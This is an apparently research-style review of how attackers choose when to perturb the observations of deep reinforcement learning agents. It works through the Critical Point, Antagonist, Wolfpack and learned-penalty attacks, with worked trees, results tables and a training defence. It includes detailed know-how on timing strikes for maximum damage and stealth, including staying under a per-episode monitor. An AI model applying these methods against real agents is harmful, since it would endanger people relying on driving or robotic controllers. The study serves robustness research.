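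Ranking steps by the loss from striking each one alone would mislead an attacker, even if those losses were exact. A single strike reduces the agent's discounted return by 1.62 at step 2, by 0.0081 at step 1 and by nothing at step 0. The two highest-ranked steps are therefore 1 and 2, but striking both does no more damage than striking step 2 alone.

A more careful attacker could add one strike at a time, replaying the game with the earlier choices in place. That works in this tree, because the attacker would pick step 2 first and then find that adding step 0 leads to −10. But if both rewards reached by going left and then right were −2, step 1 would be the best single strike, no second strike would improve on it, and the attacker would never find −10.

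The tree also shows how attacking more steps can do less damage. Attacking all three steps leads to −1, because the attack at step 1 steers the agent away from the dangerous state. To get the agent there, the attacker must let it make its own choice at step 1. This may help explain a result reported in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), where attacks with learned timing outperformed an attack on every step.

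Yu and colleagues designed the tree to defeat the rules, so it doesn't show how often they fail in practice. But similar situations are plausible. Suppose a car can take either of two equally fast roads, one of which runs along a cliff. If the car never makes steering mistakes, it has no reason to prefer either road. An attacker who can cause one steering mistake later has a good reason to send it along the cliff.

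### When strikes should come together

Control engineers have worked out the best schedule for some systems in which strikes affect one another. In *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network* (2018), an attacker jams a wireless channel used for remote estimation. An attacker with n jams makes the final estimate as inaccurate as possible by using them all in a row at the end.

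Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, find something similar for attacks that block control signals to a machine. Their measure of how far the machine is from balance can grow by at most a fixed factor during each blocked tick, and shrinks when signals get through. Their upper bound on the measure is therefore highest when the blocked ticks are consecutive, though the actual damage may be well below the bound.

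Bunching strikes makes sense in these systems because an undisturbed step gives them a chance to recover. But in Yu and colleagues' tree, the undisturbed step takes the agent further into danger, so the best strikes have a gap between them. An attacker therefore needs to know what the agent will do when left alone to decide whether to bunch strikes.

Experiments by Haroon and colleagues also suggest that strikes with no immediate effect can matter. One of their attackers blocks a signal only if a one-tick prediction shows the machine becoming less stable. Against a standard controller flying a simulated quadrotor, it caused a crash in 58% of episodes. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, without this restriction, caused a crash in every episode. They left out the restriction because it would forbid strikes near the balance point that do no harm at first but are needed to push the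 machine away from it. The trained attacker also learned how long to keep blocking, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference. On a simulated pendulum, which has simpler dynamics, the one-tick test did about as well as training.

### Q-values that assume the attack is over

The rules fail on the tree even though the agent's Q-values are correct. Those Q-values give the return if nobody interferes again, but an attacker with strikes left can. At step 0, going right has a Q-value of 0.81, but its value is −8.1 if one more strike is coming.

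Russo and Proutiere made this argument in 2019 about methods for choosing perturbations, calling attacks based on the agent's unperturbed policy or Q-values a "first-order approximation of an optimal attack". To assess a perturbation properly, the attacker needs Q-values that account for how the agent will behave under the rest of the attack. Their attacker has no budget limit and can perturb every step, but the criticism also applies to timing rules, because they use the same outputs.

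The network's outputs for one observation also don't directly show where a wrong action would lead. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that most early attacks, whether timed or at every step, may miss the worst action because they usually don't infer how the environment behaves.

The best decision also depends on how many strikes the attacker has left, not just on the observation. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) represents a timing rule as a function that takes an observation and returns true or false. At step 0 of the tree, the right output is true with two strikes left but false with one, because a single strike there would achieve nothing and the attacker should save it for step 2.

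### An agent that plays better under attack

The Q-values may also be wrong. Yu and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers the most extreme case, an agent whose value estimates have the wrong sign. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a and then the worst possible action in every later state. The agent estimates this value as −Q(s, a) and takes the action with the highest estimate, which is the one with the lowest Q(s, a). It therefore already earns the lowest possible return, and a strike that makes it take an action with a different Q(s, a) increases that return.

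A Pong agent like this would confidently move away from the ball. Suppose that, just before the ball arrives, moving towards it is worth 1 and moving away is worth −1. The agent estimates these values as −1 and 1, so its preference gap at temperature 1 is about 0.76. An attacker using a threshold of 0.5 would attack, making the agent move towards the ball.

No timing rule could hurt this agent, so the proposition shows less about timing than it may seem to. The best attack is to do nothing, and the recursion gives the same answer. The more realistic problem for an attacker is an agent that plays well overall but is confidently wrong in some states. Attacking in those states uses up the budget and may help the agent.

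Ordinary estimation errors can also make a state look critical when it isn't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that errors of any kind can bias values upward when an agent takes the highest of several estimates. The lowest estimate tends to be too low for the same reason. In one of the paper's examples, ten actions are worth the same in every state, but their estimates differ because they come from different samples of states. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of ten estimates exceeds the lowest by about 0.31 on average, although the true gap is zero.

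The estimate for the worst action may be particularly unreliable, since a trained agent rarely takes it. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021), which concerns agents trained on a fixed set of recorded data, warns that neural networks give wrong values for actions missing from the data. An agent that learns by playing has more chance to correct its estimates, because it tends to choose the actions it overrates and can see the results, but it may never try the actions it underrates.

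### Confidence and consequence

For an agent that outputs only probabilities, the preference gap can be a poor guide to the loss ℓ(s), because training can push nearly all the probability onto the better of two actions even if their values are 1.00 and 0.99. This is consistent with the TORCS driving agent's strong preferences on straight roads.

The opposite error happens when the agent has several good options and one terrible one. Suppose it splits its probability evenly between four safe actions and gives none to a fatal fifth. The preference gap is only 0.25 and the normalised entropy is 0.86, so by either measure the choice seems hardly to matter. The value gap would identify this state as critical if the Q-values were accurate. It is measured in units of return and needs no softmax, so it avoids both errors, but it still doesn't account for later strikes.

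### Wrong actions that the attacker cannot induce

Using the value gap also means assuming that the attacker can induce the worst action, which is probably least safe in the states that the preference rule selects. Russo and Proutiere show that the smoothness of a policy limits the damage an attack can do. When a policy is smooth, its actions change only gradually as the observation changes, so a small perturbation can shift their probabilities only slightly. An action with a probability of 0.99 must lose much more probability than one with 0.5 before another action becomes more likely. A rule that selects strong preferences may therefore select the moments when a perturbation is most likely to fail.

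Failed strikes still use up the budget. If a strike succeeds with probability p and otherwise has no effect, the agent's expected loss is p times the loss from a successful strike. A 90% chance of a 0.5 loss is therefore better for the attacker than a 30% chance of a 1.0 loss. Yu and colleagues saw more failures when they computed perturbations on a substitute agent, and they suspect that these failures are why the choice of moments made little difference in games other than Pong. An attacker who has the victim's weights can first run the perturbed observation through a copy of the network and save the strike if the action doesn't change. An attacker with only a substitute can run the same check, but the victim may respond differently.

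## How does an attack that plans several steps ahead pick its moment?

An attacker who can predict what the game will do next can test an attack before making it. In 2017, Lin and colleagues used prediction in a second method, the enchanting attack, which plans a route to a state the attacker chooses and perturbs observations to lead the agent there. They report a success rate above 70%. But the attacker has to control the agent along the whole route, and Sun and colleagues point out that this gets harder as the route gets longer. In their Critical Point Attack, published in 2020, the attacker predicts only a few steps ahead and uses the predictions to decide whether to attack now or wait.

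### Rehearsing every short attack

Before the episode, the attacker trains a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and an action. The attacker also needs a copy of the agent's policy to predict how the agent will respond. The attack has three parameters. N is how many steps in a row to perturb, M (at least N) is how many steps ahead to look, and Δ is a damage threshold.

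At each step t, the attacker:

1. predicts the undisturbed future, letting the policy choose the actions and the model predict the resulting states, up to state s_{t+M};
2. lists every possible sequence of N actions and, for each one, predicts the state s′_{t+M} that results if the agent takes those actions and then chooses freely for the other M − N steps;
3. scores each sequence by |T(s′_{t+M}) − T(s_{t+M})|, where the divergence function T measures how much danger the agent is in;
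4. perturbs the next N observations to induce a sequence whose score exceeds Δ or, if there isn't one, does nothing and starts again at step t + 1.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a car in the driving simulator TORCS, using N = 1 and M = 3. At step 36, no steering angle would have put the car in much danger. At step 64, one angle would have taken it far from the centre of the road by step 67, so the attacker struck then.

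This search can find a strike that does no damage until a later one follows. In Yu and colleagues' tree, the best two strikes are at steps 0 and 2, and the first does no harm by itself. An attacker who uses N = 3 and measures damage by the final reward can check all eight routes from step 0 and find the one that leads to −10. Forcing the agent onto that route takes only two strikes, because the agent goes right at step 1 without being attacked.

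With N = 2, the attacker considers only two consecutive actions and never finds the outcome of −10. The result then depends on the threshold Δ. If Δ is a little below 1, the attacker strikes at step 0 and leaves the agent with 0. If Δ is between 1 and 2, the attacker waits until step 1, where striking leaves the agent with −1. The attack predicts the effect of striking now but doesn't check whether striking later would do more damage.

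Sun and colleagues also describe the last step in two ways. The attacker picks the most damaging sequence in their text, but the first sequence that exceeds Δ in their pseudocode. With N = 3 and Δ = 1.5 in Yu and colleagues' tree, an attacker following the pseudocode could settle for left, left, right, which ends in −1.

### A hand-written measure of danger

The divergence function T should be large in the states the agent most needs to avoid, and the attacker must write a new one for each task. For TORCS, Sun and colleagues use the car's distance from the centre of the road. For Breakout, they use T(s) = p(s) · δ(s), where p is the probability that the ball falls to the bottom of the screen and δ is the distance between the ball and the paddle. They use the same formula for Pong, except that p is the probability that the ball approaches the right edge, which the agent defends.

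Suppose the ball in Breakout is certain to fall (p = 1). After two more steps, the paddle will be 4 units from the ball if the attacker does nothing and 30 units away if the attacker forces two wrong moves. The score is 30 − 4 = 26, so an attacker with a threshold of Δ = 25 would strike. If the ball were rising, p would be close to 0 and so would the score, however far the paddle had moved.

Sun and colleagues tried using the reward as the measure, which seems more natural because the attacker wants to reduce it and wouldn't need to write anything by hand. The predicted rewards became inaccurate as they looked further ahead, though they give no figures. Pong probably adds another problem, because the reward stays at 0 until someone wins the point. Two steps before the ball arrives, every simulated sequence may therefore have the same reward. The distance between ball and paddle, by contrast,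 changes as soon as the paddle moves the wrong way.

The reward in TORCS changes at every step, but it depends on speed as well as danger. It equals the car's speed times the cosine of its angle to the road, minus the speed times its distance from the centre. A car driving straight ahead at a distance of 0.3 therefore earns more than a car in the exact centre at half the speed. The distance alone is a better indicator of which car is about to leave the road.

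Because the score is the absolute value of the difference, a forced turn that rescues the car can score as high as one that endangers it. If the car is heading for a distance of 0.9 and the turn would bring it back to 0.05, the score is 0.85, the same as for a turn that would take it to 0.9 instead of 0.05. This should rarely matter with a good driver, who is seldom far from the centre, but it could waste strikes on a bad one. The same paper's Antagonist Attack avoids hand-written measures by learning from the agent's reward when to strike.

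### Two steps in Atari

Sun and colleagues attacked A3C agents in Pong and Breakout and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They raised N until the paddle missed the ball, which happened at N = 2 in both games. They also set M to 2, because the effect of a wrong move shows immediately. The two-step attack greatly reduced the average return for any Δ between about 9 and 56 in Pong and between 23 and 43 in Breakout. A lower Δ lets the attacker act when there is little to gain, and a higher one may prevent it from attacking at all.

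Lin and colleagues' preference rule needed six steps in Pong and five in Breakout for the same effect, but better timing may not explain much of why the planning attack needed fewer. When Sun and colleagues plotted their damage score and the preference gap over the same episode, the two measures pointed to similar moments. The planning attack probably saved steps mainly by choosing two actions that work together and then stopping. The preference rule induces the least preferred action separately at each step, so two consecutive attacks could move the paddle in opposite directions. It also keeps attacking as long as the gap stays above the threshold.

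### One step on the road

The TORCS driver was trained with DDPG, a method for continuous actions. It read sensors for speed, engine speed, distance from the centre and distance to nearby objects, and chose a steering angle from −1 to 1. The attacker tested 200 angles, 0.01 apart, at every step. One perturbed step was enough to make the car crash, but the crash took a couple of steps to develop, so M was 3.

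To check the predictions, Sun and colleagues scored every angle at every step of a drive, then forced the same wrong turns in the simulator to see which ones caused a crash. The attack predicted the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. This figure is hard to judge because Sun and colleagues don't separate false alarms from missed opportunities. If most wrong turns are harmless, an attacker who always predicted "safe" would also be right most of the time.

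Over 2,000 episodes with different thresholds, the attack worked best with Δ at about 0.82, where it usually caused a collision or loss of control. TORCS measures distance from the centre of the track on a scale where the edge is at 1, so the attacker waited for a moment when one wrong turn would shift the car by most of the distance from the centre to the edge.

In TORCS, unlike in Atari, the planning attack chose different moments from the preference rule. The preference rule, which needed to attack about 80 of the 400 steps, favoured steps 65 to 95 of one drive, where the road was straight. The planning attack favoured steps 105 to 135, when the car was close to a corner. Sun and colleagues attribute the agent's strong preferences on the straight to the higher reward it earns there. Near the corner the car is unstable, and one wrong turn is enough for the attack to succeed. This is better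 evidence for planning than the Atari results, because the preference gap was high in the wrong place and changing the threshold would not have fixed that.

The result shows how little wrong steering it takes to crash this car. It is less clear how small a change to the sensors would cause that steering. When the attacker simulates a sequence of actions, it assumes it can induce every one of them. Sun and colleagues rely on the C&W method, which they say can fool a network on any input, and they don't limit the size of the perturbation. They also describe the method only for agents that choose from a list of actions, not for a driver that outputs a steering angle.

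### The cost of looking ahead

The count of one or two perturbed steps excludes the data needed to prepare the attack. Sun and colleagues trained the prediction model on about 20 million frames and tested it on another 5 million, all taken from the agent's own training. An attacker without access to that training would have to collect the frames from another copy of the game or simulator, and would also need practice episodes to choose Δ.

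For Atari, the model predicted the contents of the console's memory instead of images, because the memory holds quantities such as the ball's position directly. This makes prediction easier, but the attacker has to read the game's memory as well as the agent's input. To predict the undisturbed future, the attacker also needs to know which action the agent will choose at the second step. The agent chooses from images, but the model predicts only memory, and Sun and colleagues don't explain how the attacker finds the agent's action without an image.

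The number of sequences is the number of actions raised to the power N. Six actions and N = 2 give 36 sequences. In Pong, the attacker could reduce this to nine, because Kos and Song found only three actions with different effects. With 200 steering angles, there are 40,000 sequences for N = 2 and 8 million for N = 3.

The attacker also has to repeat the search at every step until it finds one to attack. In TORCS, predicting three states for each of 200 angles takes 600 predictions per step, or up to 240,000 in an episode of 400 steps, to choose one perturbation. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes that timed attacks compute perturbations for only a fraction of the steps. For the Critical Point Attack, this saves computation only if computing the skipped perturbations would have taken more than the search does.

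Searching by sampling takes less computation. Xiong and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to plan harmful actions for agents with continuous controls. It tries a random sample of action sequences, keeps the most harmful ones, draws a new sample similar to those, and repeats. It may miss the worst sequence, but the attacker can decide how many to try. A learned model can also help with the perturbations. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* introduced a two-step attack that uses a learned model of how the body moves. On simulated bodies including a walker and a humanoid, the attack was much more effective and efficient than attacks without a model.

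### Learning which frames to perturb

Listing every possible action sequence is impractical for most robots. A simulated walker with six joints and only ten settings per joint has a million possible actions at each step and a trillion possible two-step sequences. The Tentative Frame Attack, which Qiaoben and colleagues proposed in 2021 for continuous control, doesn't need such a list. It computes the perturbations with a fixed method and trains a separate strategy to choose which frames to perturb. This training happens online, while the victim is acting, so the attacker learns from experience what a perturbation at a given moment leads to.

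A well-trained strategy should never do worse than perturbing every frame with the same perturbations, because it can choose to perturb every frame. It can do better, as theirs did, only if some perturbations help the agent, like the extra strike in Yu and colleagues' tree.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same lead author, gives a similar example in a small grid world. At one square, the routes to the best and worst outcomes both go right, so an attacker who perturbs every step pushes the agent away from the worst outcome.

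A second grid world shows that an attacker with good timing can still fail to cause the worst outcome if it can't choose which wrong action the agent takes. At the crucial square, the agent moves right if left alone and down if the attacker perturbs its observation, but the worst outcome lies in another direction. The Critical Point Attack chooses both the moment and the actions, so it can send the agent there if it can induce those actions.

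### Choosing when to attack a team

Agents that work together can make up for one another's mistakes. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed to prevent this and tests it on teams fighting battles in the video game StarCraft II. The attacker replaces the agents' actions directly instead of perturbing their observations, so it doesn't have to work out which actions it can induce. It can attack at only a limited number of steps, so it still has to decide when to do so.

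The Wolfpack attack first makes one randomly chosen agent take the action that is worst for the team. For the next three steps, it does the same to the teammates most likely to help. To find them, the attacker estimates how the first attack would change each teammate's Q-values, then picks the ones whose preferences would change most. In a battle with eight marines on each side, the attacker targets three teammates, so the four-step attack replaces at most ten actions.

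To choose when to begin, the attacker uses a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on past battles to predict the coming states. It then adds up the team's losses over the four steps of the attack:

ΔQ^WP_t = [Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_t, ã_t)] + … + [Q(s_{t+3}, a_{t+3}) − Q(s_{t+3}, ã_{t+3})].

Here Q is the Q-value of the team's combined action, a is the action the team chose, and ã is that action with the attacker's replacements.

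Each bracketed loss assumes that the attack ends after that step, an assumption that causes errors in the simpler timing rules. But the attacker evaluates each loss in the state that the earlier replacements led to, so the sum also includes the damage from moving the team into a worse position. Apart from discounting, the sum would equal the full damage of the attack if the Q-values and predicted states were exact. Even then, the attack might not be the most damaging one possible. Each replacement is the worst action according to the current Q-values, so the attacker would have no reason to choose a harmless action that sets up a much more damaging one later.

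The attacker calculates this sum for an attack starting now and for each of the next 19 steps, then puts the 20 results through a softmax. The first output is the probability of starting now. Suppose the team would lose 2 if the attack started now and 1 if it started at any of the other 19 steps. At a temperature of 0.1, the attack almost certainly starts now. At 0.5 the probability falls to about 0.28, and at 10 it is 0.055, barely more than one in 20. This rule compares the present moment with the next 19 steps, rather than with a fixed threshold as the Critical Point Attack does.

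Lee and colleagues keep some randomness because they also use the attack for training. Their defence, WALL, trains the team under the Wolfpack attack so that the agents learn to cover for each other. At very low temperatures, the attack always hit the same kinds of moments, and the trained teams coped less well with other attacks. At very high temperatures, it often missed the critical moments, which also made the training less effective. They chose a temperature of 0.5.

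The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged over six scenarios. All the teams use QMIX, a standard method for training cooperating agents. EGA is an earlier attack that combines several trained attackers, each targeting one agent at a time. ROMANCE is a defence that trains against EGA.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training with random attacks | ROMANCE | WALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
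| None | 98.7 | 99.3 | 97.0 | 99.4 |
| Random | 78.6 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 95.9 |
| EGA | 69.6 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 93.6 |
| Wolfpack | 39.4 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 93.4 |

The damage varied widely between scenarios. In one, the team with ordinary training still won 84.4% of its battles under the Wolfpack attack. With eight marines on each side, a single four-step Wolfpack attack reduced its win rate from 97.6% to 11.4%, while EGA reduced it to 71.2%. Much of the gap between the two attacks may come from attacking several agents at once instead of one. To test the timing separately, Lee and colleagues kept the rest of the Wolfpack attack the same but started it at random steps. In both scenarios tested, the randomly timed attack did less damage, and the teams that trained against it were less robust.

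WALL's biggest lead was against the attack it trained on, but it also had the highest average win rate against random attacks and against EGA, where it beat ROMANCE, which trains on EGA. In one battle, the attacker chose to begin at step 6 and targeted the helpers from steps 7 to 9. The team with ordinary training lost all its agents. The WALL team won because its unattacked agents moved in to protect the others.

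## Can an attacker learn when to strike by trial and error?

An attacker who can practise on the victim doesn't need the model of the game or the hand-written measure of danger that the Critical Point Attack requires. The attacker can try strikes at different moments, record how much reward the victim loses, and gradually shift towards the strikes that reduce the reward most. This is reinforcement learning, so the algorithms that train victims can also train attackers.

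### The victim as part of the environment

To the attacker, the game and the victim together form one environment. At each step, the attacker sees the true state and decides whether to perturb the victim's observation. The victim acts on the observation it receives, the game moves to its next state, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's. McMahan and colleagues showed that attacking a fixed policy is a Markov decision process. A learning attacker doesn't need to list the process's states or know its transition probabilities, because it can learn from the states and transitions it samples in practice episodes.

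An attacker who learns this way can also avoid the main error of the simple timing rules, which use the victim's Q-values and so ignore any later interference. The attacker's own Q-values estimate the value of a strike given the strikes that will follow. In Yu and colleagues' three-step tree, the strike at step 0 does no harm by itself, but with enough practice the attacker would learn that it can lead to a reward of −10.

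### A second agent that picks the moment and the action

Sun and colleagues published one such attack, the Antagonist Attack, in 2020 alongside the Critical Point Attack. A second neural network, the antagonist, receives the state s_t and outputs a number p_t and a target action a′_t. If p_t is above 0.5 and the attacker has made fewer than N strikes in the episode, the attacker uses the C&W method to find a perturbation that makes the victim choose a′_t. Otherwise the victim sees the true observation. Training adjusts the antagonist to minimize the victim's total reward.

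In the pseudocode, the victim responds to the perturbed observation during training. If a perturbation fails, the antagonist gets the result of the action the victim took instead, so it can learn to avoid target actions it can't induce. The Critical Point Attack, by contrast, assumes that every action can be induced.

The cap on strikes is the weak point, because the antagonist's input doesn't include the number of strikes left. It therefore has to make the same decision in a given state whether it has one strike left or several. Its output also stops having any effect once the strikes run out, and because its input doesn't show this, training is probably noisier.

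*Learning to Attack* (2026) describes an attacker whose timing does depend on the remaining budget. Its victims are contextual bandits, which make a series of separate choices, each based on new information called the context. The attacker scores each context on the chance that a perturbation will work, the harm it would do and how hard it would be to detect. With b attacks left and T − t rounds to go, the weight on harm is 1 + γ · b/(T − t) and the weight on stealth is 1 + η · (1 − b/(T − t)), where γ and η are constants. If both constants are 1, an attacker with 80 attacks left for 100 rounds gives harm a weight of 1.8 and stealth 1.2. With 20 attacks left, the weights swap. The threshold for attacking also changes with the budget. But timing is easier here than in a game, because in a standard bandit problem one choice doesn't affect the next context.

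Sun and colleagues trained antagonists with limits of one to five strikes and averaged their results over 20 random seeds. The table shows how many strikes the antagonists needed to break the Atari agents or greatly reduce the reward of the robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

| Task | Victim | Strikes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | 3 per life |
| Breakout | A3C | 3 per life |
| InvertedPendulum (balancing a pole) | PPO | 2 |
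| Hopper (one leg) | PPO | 1 |
| HalfCheetah (running on two legs) | PPO | 5 |
| Walker2d (walking on two legs) | PPO | 3 |

In Atari, the antagonist needed three strikes, fewer than the preference rule but more than the Critical Point Attack, which needed two. An antagonist capped at two could have made the same two strikes, so training must have failed to find them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the antagonist's lack of domain knowledge, which leaves it to explore the whole state space. The counts in the table are therefore upper limits on the number of strikes an attacker needs.

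The differences between the robots are probably partly due to the task rules. In the standard versions, the episode ends when a hopper or walker falls, and the agent loses all later reward. A HalfCheetah episode continues after a stumble, so the agent can recover. The attack on HalfCheetah needed five strikes, the largest cap tested.

The table doesn't show how much of the damage comes from timing, because the antagonist also learns which action to induce. Sun and colleagues could have isolated the effect of timing by keeping the learned target actions and striking at random steps.

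### A price on every strike

Yu and colleagues separate timing from the choice of action. Their attacker decides only whether to strike (b_t = 1) or not (b_t = 0), and a ready-made method supplies the perturbation. They replace the cap with a price λ for each strike, so the attacker's reward at each step is

−r(s_t, a_t) − λb_t,

where a_t is the action the victim takes after seeing the clean or perturbed observation. A strike is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce the victim's return by more than λ, including its effect on what later strikes can do.

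They first tested this on their tree. The best pair of strikes lowers the final reward from 1 to −10, a gain of 11 for the attacker, so two strikes are worthwhile if the penalty per strike, λ, is below 5.5. The trained attacker's behavior matched this calculation. It did nothing when λ was 10 and found the best pair when λ was 1 or 0.1.

For a real game, the attacker has to guess a suitable price. Yu and colleagues suggest starting near the average loss per step that a completely successful attack would cause:

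λ ≈ (return without an attack − lowest possible return) / steps per episode.

The formula gives 0.016 for Pong, where their victim averaged 18.4 points, the lowest possible score is −21, and an episode lasted about 2,499 steps. It gives 7.28 for Riverraid, where the victim scored 12,912. They eventually used 0.1 for Pong and 10 for Riverraid. The formula is only a rough starting point, and it does not predict how many strikes an attacker will make at that value.

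### Is a price the same as a budget?

Yu and colleagues claim to prove that giving the attacker a budget is equivalent to penalizing its attacks. According to their Proposition 3, for every budget that constrains the attacker there is a penalty λ that leads to the same best attacks, and for every penalty there is such a budget. If this were true of a cap on each episode, an attacker could ignore the cap during training and adjust λ instead.

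The proof describes an attack policy by the average number of times it strikes, and the average number of times it holds back, in each state. The victim's expected return and the expected number of strikes are both weighted sums of these averages, so minimising the return for a given expected number of strikes is a linear programme. A standard theorem then guarantees that a suitable penalty per strike exists. But the original problem limits the number of strikes in every episode, while the proof limits only the average across episodes, so an attacker could strike ten times in one episode and not at all in the next.

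This difference matters in the tree. With a cap of one strike, the best attack is at step 2 and leaves the agent with −1. We can check whether any penalty per strike produces this attack by adding the penalties to the agent's final reward. The attacker wants the lowest total.

| Attack | Final reward | Total with price λ |
|---|---|---|
| No strikes | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2 | −1 | −1 + λ |
| Steps 0 and 2 | −10 | −10 + 2λ |

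The single strike beats doing nothing only if λ is below 2 and beats the pair only if λ is above 9. No value of λ satisfies both, so the proposition is false for a cap of one strike per episode.

It does work if the limit is an average of one strike per episode. The attacker can toss a coin at the start of each episode and strike twice on heads and not at all on tails. This averages one strike and leaves the agent with −4.5 on average, far worse for the agent than −1. With a penalty of 5.5 per strike, striking twice and not striking both have a total of 1, so the attacker is indifferent between them.

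An average limit could suit an attacker who pays for computation by the hour, but it works less well if a monitor raises an alarm after a certain number of altered observations in one episode. The exact recursion described earlier enforces a cap by counting the strikes left, and it needs no penalty on strikes. The Antagonist Attack includes a cap but no count of the strikes left, and Yu and colleagues' attacker has neither. They acknowledge that an attacker with a strict budget may struggle to find the matching λ.

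### Four Atari games at the same attack rate

The proof's weakness doesn't affect the experiments much, because Yu and colleagues compare methods at equal average attack rates. Their victims were DQN agents from a public collection, and the attacker was another DQN with the same network design. The attack perturbed only the newest of the four input frames, using the gradient-sign method with ε = 0.01, about two and a half grey levels. The games also had some randomness, repeating the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the one the victim had just chosen.

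They trained one attacker per game for 200 million frames, the same number used to train the victim. They then measured how often each attacker struck and set the other methods to the same rate. The table gives the victim's average score over ten episodes, where lower scores mean more damage.

| Game | Attack rate | No attack | Random steps | Value rule | Preference rule | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
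| Pong | 3.9% | 18.4 | 15.4 | 15.7 | −11.4 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1,063 | 1,292 | 1,018 | 398 | 103.5 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 1,280 | 978 | 662 | 746 | 362 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 12,912 | 8,981 | 7,014 | 3,495 | 446 |

This is much stronger evidence that timing matters than the early papers gave, because every method uses the same kind of perturbation on about the same share of steps. In Pong, the victim lost three points to random strikes but lost every point in all ten episodes to the learned attacker. The value rule did no better there than random strikes, although Kos and Song had found it very effective against their A3C agent.

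The preference rule did better than later papers suggest. It did 76% as much damage as the learned attacker in Pong and Riverraid, 69% as much in Space Invaders and 58% as much in Seaquest. It might have done better still with a different softmax temperature, or with the targeted perturbations Lin and colleagues designed it for.

Averages over ten episodes are rough. In Space Invaders, the victim scored higher under random strikes than with no attack, probably by chance, since the standard deviation between episodes was over 750 in both cases. Most of the learned attacker's leads over the simple rules are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the reported variation is between episodes, not between separately trained attackers, so it's hard to know how well a second training run would do.

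The learned attacker also learns when the gradient-sign method works, because a strike that fails to change the victim's action incurs the penalty λ and gains nothing. This advantage has little to do with critical states. The other methods strike whether or not the perturbation will succeed, and Yu and colleagues didn't let them test each perturbation on a copy of the victim first. Some of the learned attacker's lead may therefore come from wasting fewer strikes.

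In Pong and Space Invaders, the attacker chose steps spread across low, middle and high values of both the preference gap and the largest Q-value, so it had not just rediscovered one of the rules. It may have found useful combinations of strikes, as in the tree, or it may have learned where perturbations succeed.

### Small budgets and short training

The learned attacker didn't always beat simple rules. In an earlier round of tests, which added a fifth game, Battlezone, Yu and colleagues trained attackers for only 10 million frames at each of five penalties per attack. In Riverraid, simple rules did as well or better at attack rates below about 20%. In Space Invaders, Seaquest and Battlezone, where the effect of an attack varied a lot between episodes, the learned attacker was usually competitive but not clearly best.

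Yu and colleagues suggest that an attacker with a small budget needs less strategy. This is surprising, since a wasted strike matters most to an attacker with few of them. Their own results suggest that short training is the reason instead. After 200 million frames, the Riverraid attacker beat the preference rule by about 3,000 points, even though its attack rate of 17.9% was within the range where the simple rules had been competitive.

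In Space Invaders, with a penalty of 1, the attacker perturbed 26.0% of steps after 10 million frames of training and left the victim with 714 points. After 200 million frames with the same penalty, it perturbed 10.3% of steps and left the victim with 103.5 points. Longer training also reduced both the attack rate and the victim's score in the other three games.

The short runs also contain results that a perfect attacker would never produce. Lowering the penalty for each strike should never raise the victim's expected return, because the attacker can still make all the old strikes and add more. In Riverraid, cutting the penalty from 1 to 0.001 raised the attack rate from 35.3% to 92.2%, but the victim's average score rose from 407 to 616. That increase is within the variation between episodes and may be chance, but the extra strikes clearly achieved very little.

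A high penalty λ for each strike causes a different problem, because the attacker may learn to stop striking before it discovers a useful combination. An untrained attacker strikes more or less at random, so most of its strikes incur the penalty and achieve nothing. In Pong, the attacker did nothing at a penalty of 1 but perturbed 5.3% of steps at 0.1. Attacks with very small budgets may therefore be the hardest to learn, and Yu and colleagues don't test fully trained attackers at any rate below 3.9%.

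The attacker also needs a lot of practice. At the Atari's 60 frames per second, 200 million frames would take about 39 days of continuous play. A simulator can run much faster, but the attacker needs to have one, as well as a copy of the victim and access to its reward. An attacker who practised on a victim in use would make millions of bad strikes that the victim's owner could notice.

### Perturbations from a substitute agent

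Yu and colleagues also tested attackers without access to the victim's weights. They computed the perturbations on a substitute DQN agent with the same design but a different random seed, and trained the attackers for 10 million frames. In Pong, the learned attacker still beat the other methods, reducing the victim's score from 18.4 to −17.2 at an attack rate of 3.1%. In Space Invaders, Seaquest and Riverraid, neither the learned attacker nor the simple rules did better than random strikes.

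They conclude that perturbations may transfer from one agent to another, but the best steps to attack do not transfer easily. Their numbers fit the simpler explanation mentioned earlier, that too many of the perturbations failed. One Riverraid attacker perturbed 95.7% of steps, so its timing could hardly matter, yet the victim still scored 7,069. An attack that computed perturbations from the victim's own weights had reduced the score to 616 by perturbing 92.2% of steps. In Seaquest, perturbing 47.2% of steps left the victim with 978 of its usual 1,280 points.

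If most strikes fail, even perfect timing will look little better than random timing. A fairer test of whether timing transfers would choose the steps with the substitute but compute the perturbations from the victim's weights. Until someone runs that test, we can conclude that learned timing is of little use without effective perturbations, but not that different agents have different critical moments.

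### Rewarding stealth as well as damage

In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria also train a DQN to choose between attacking and doing nothing. They reward the attacker using the score mentioned earlier, which combines damage with stealth, instead of subtracting a fixed penalty for each strike.

They use the same score to compare attacks, which gives their attacker an advantage over methods designed for other goals. The preference rule, for example, cannot balance damage against stealth. The ranking could change if the score gave stealth a different weight.

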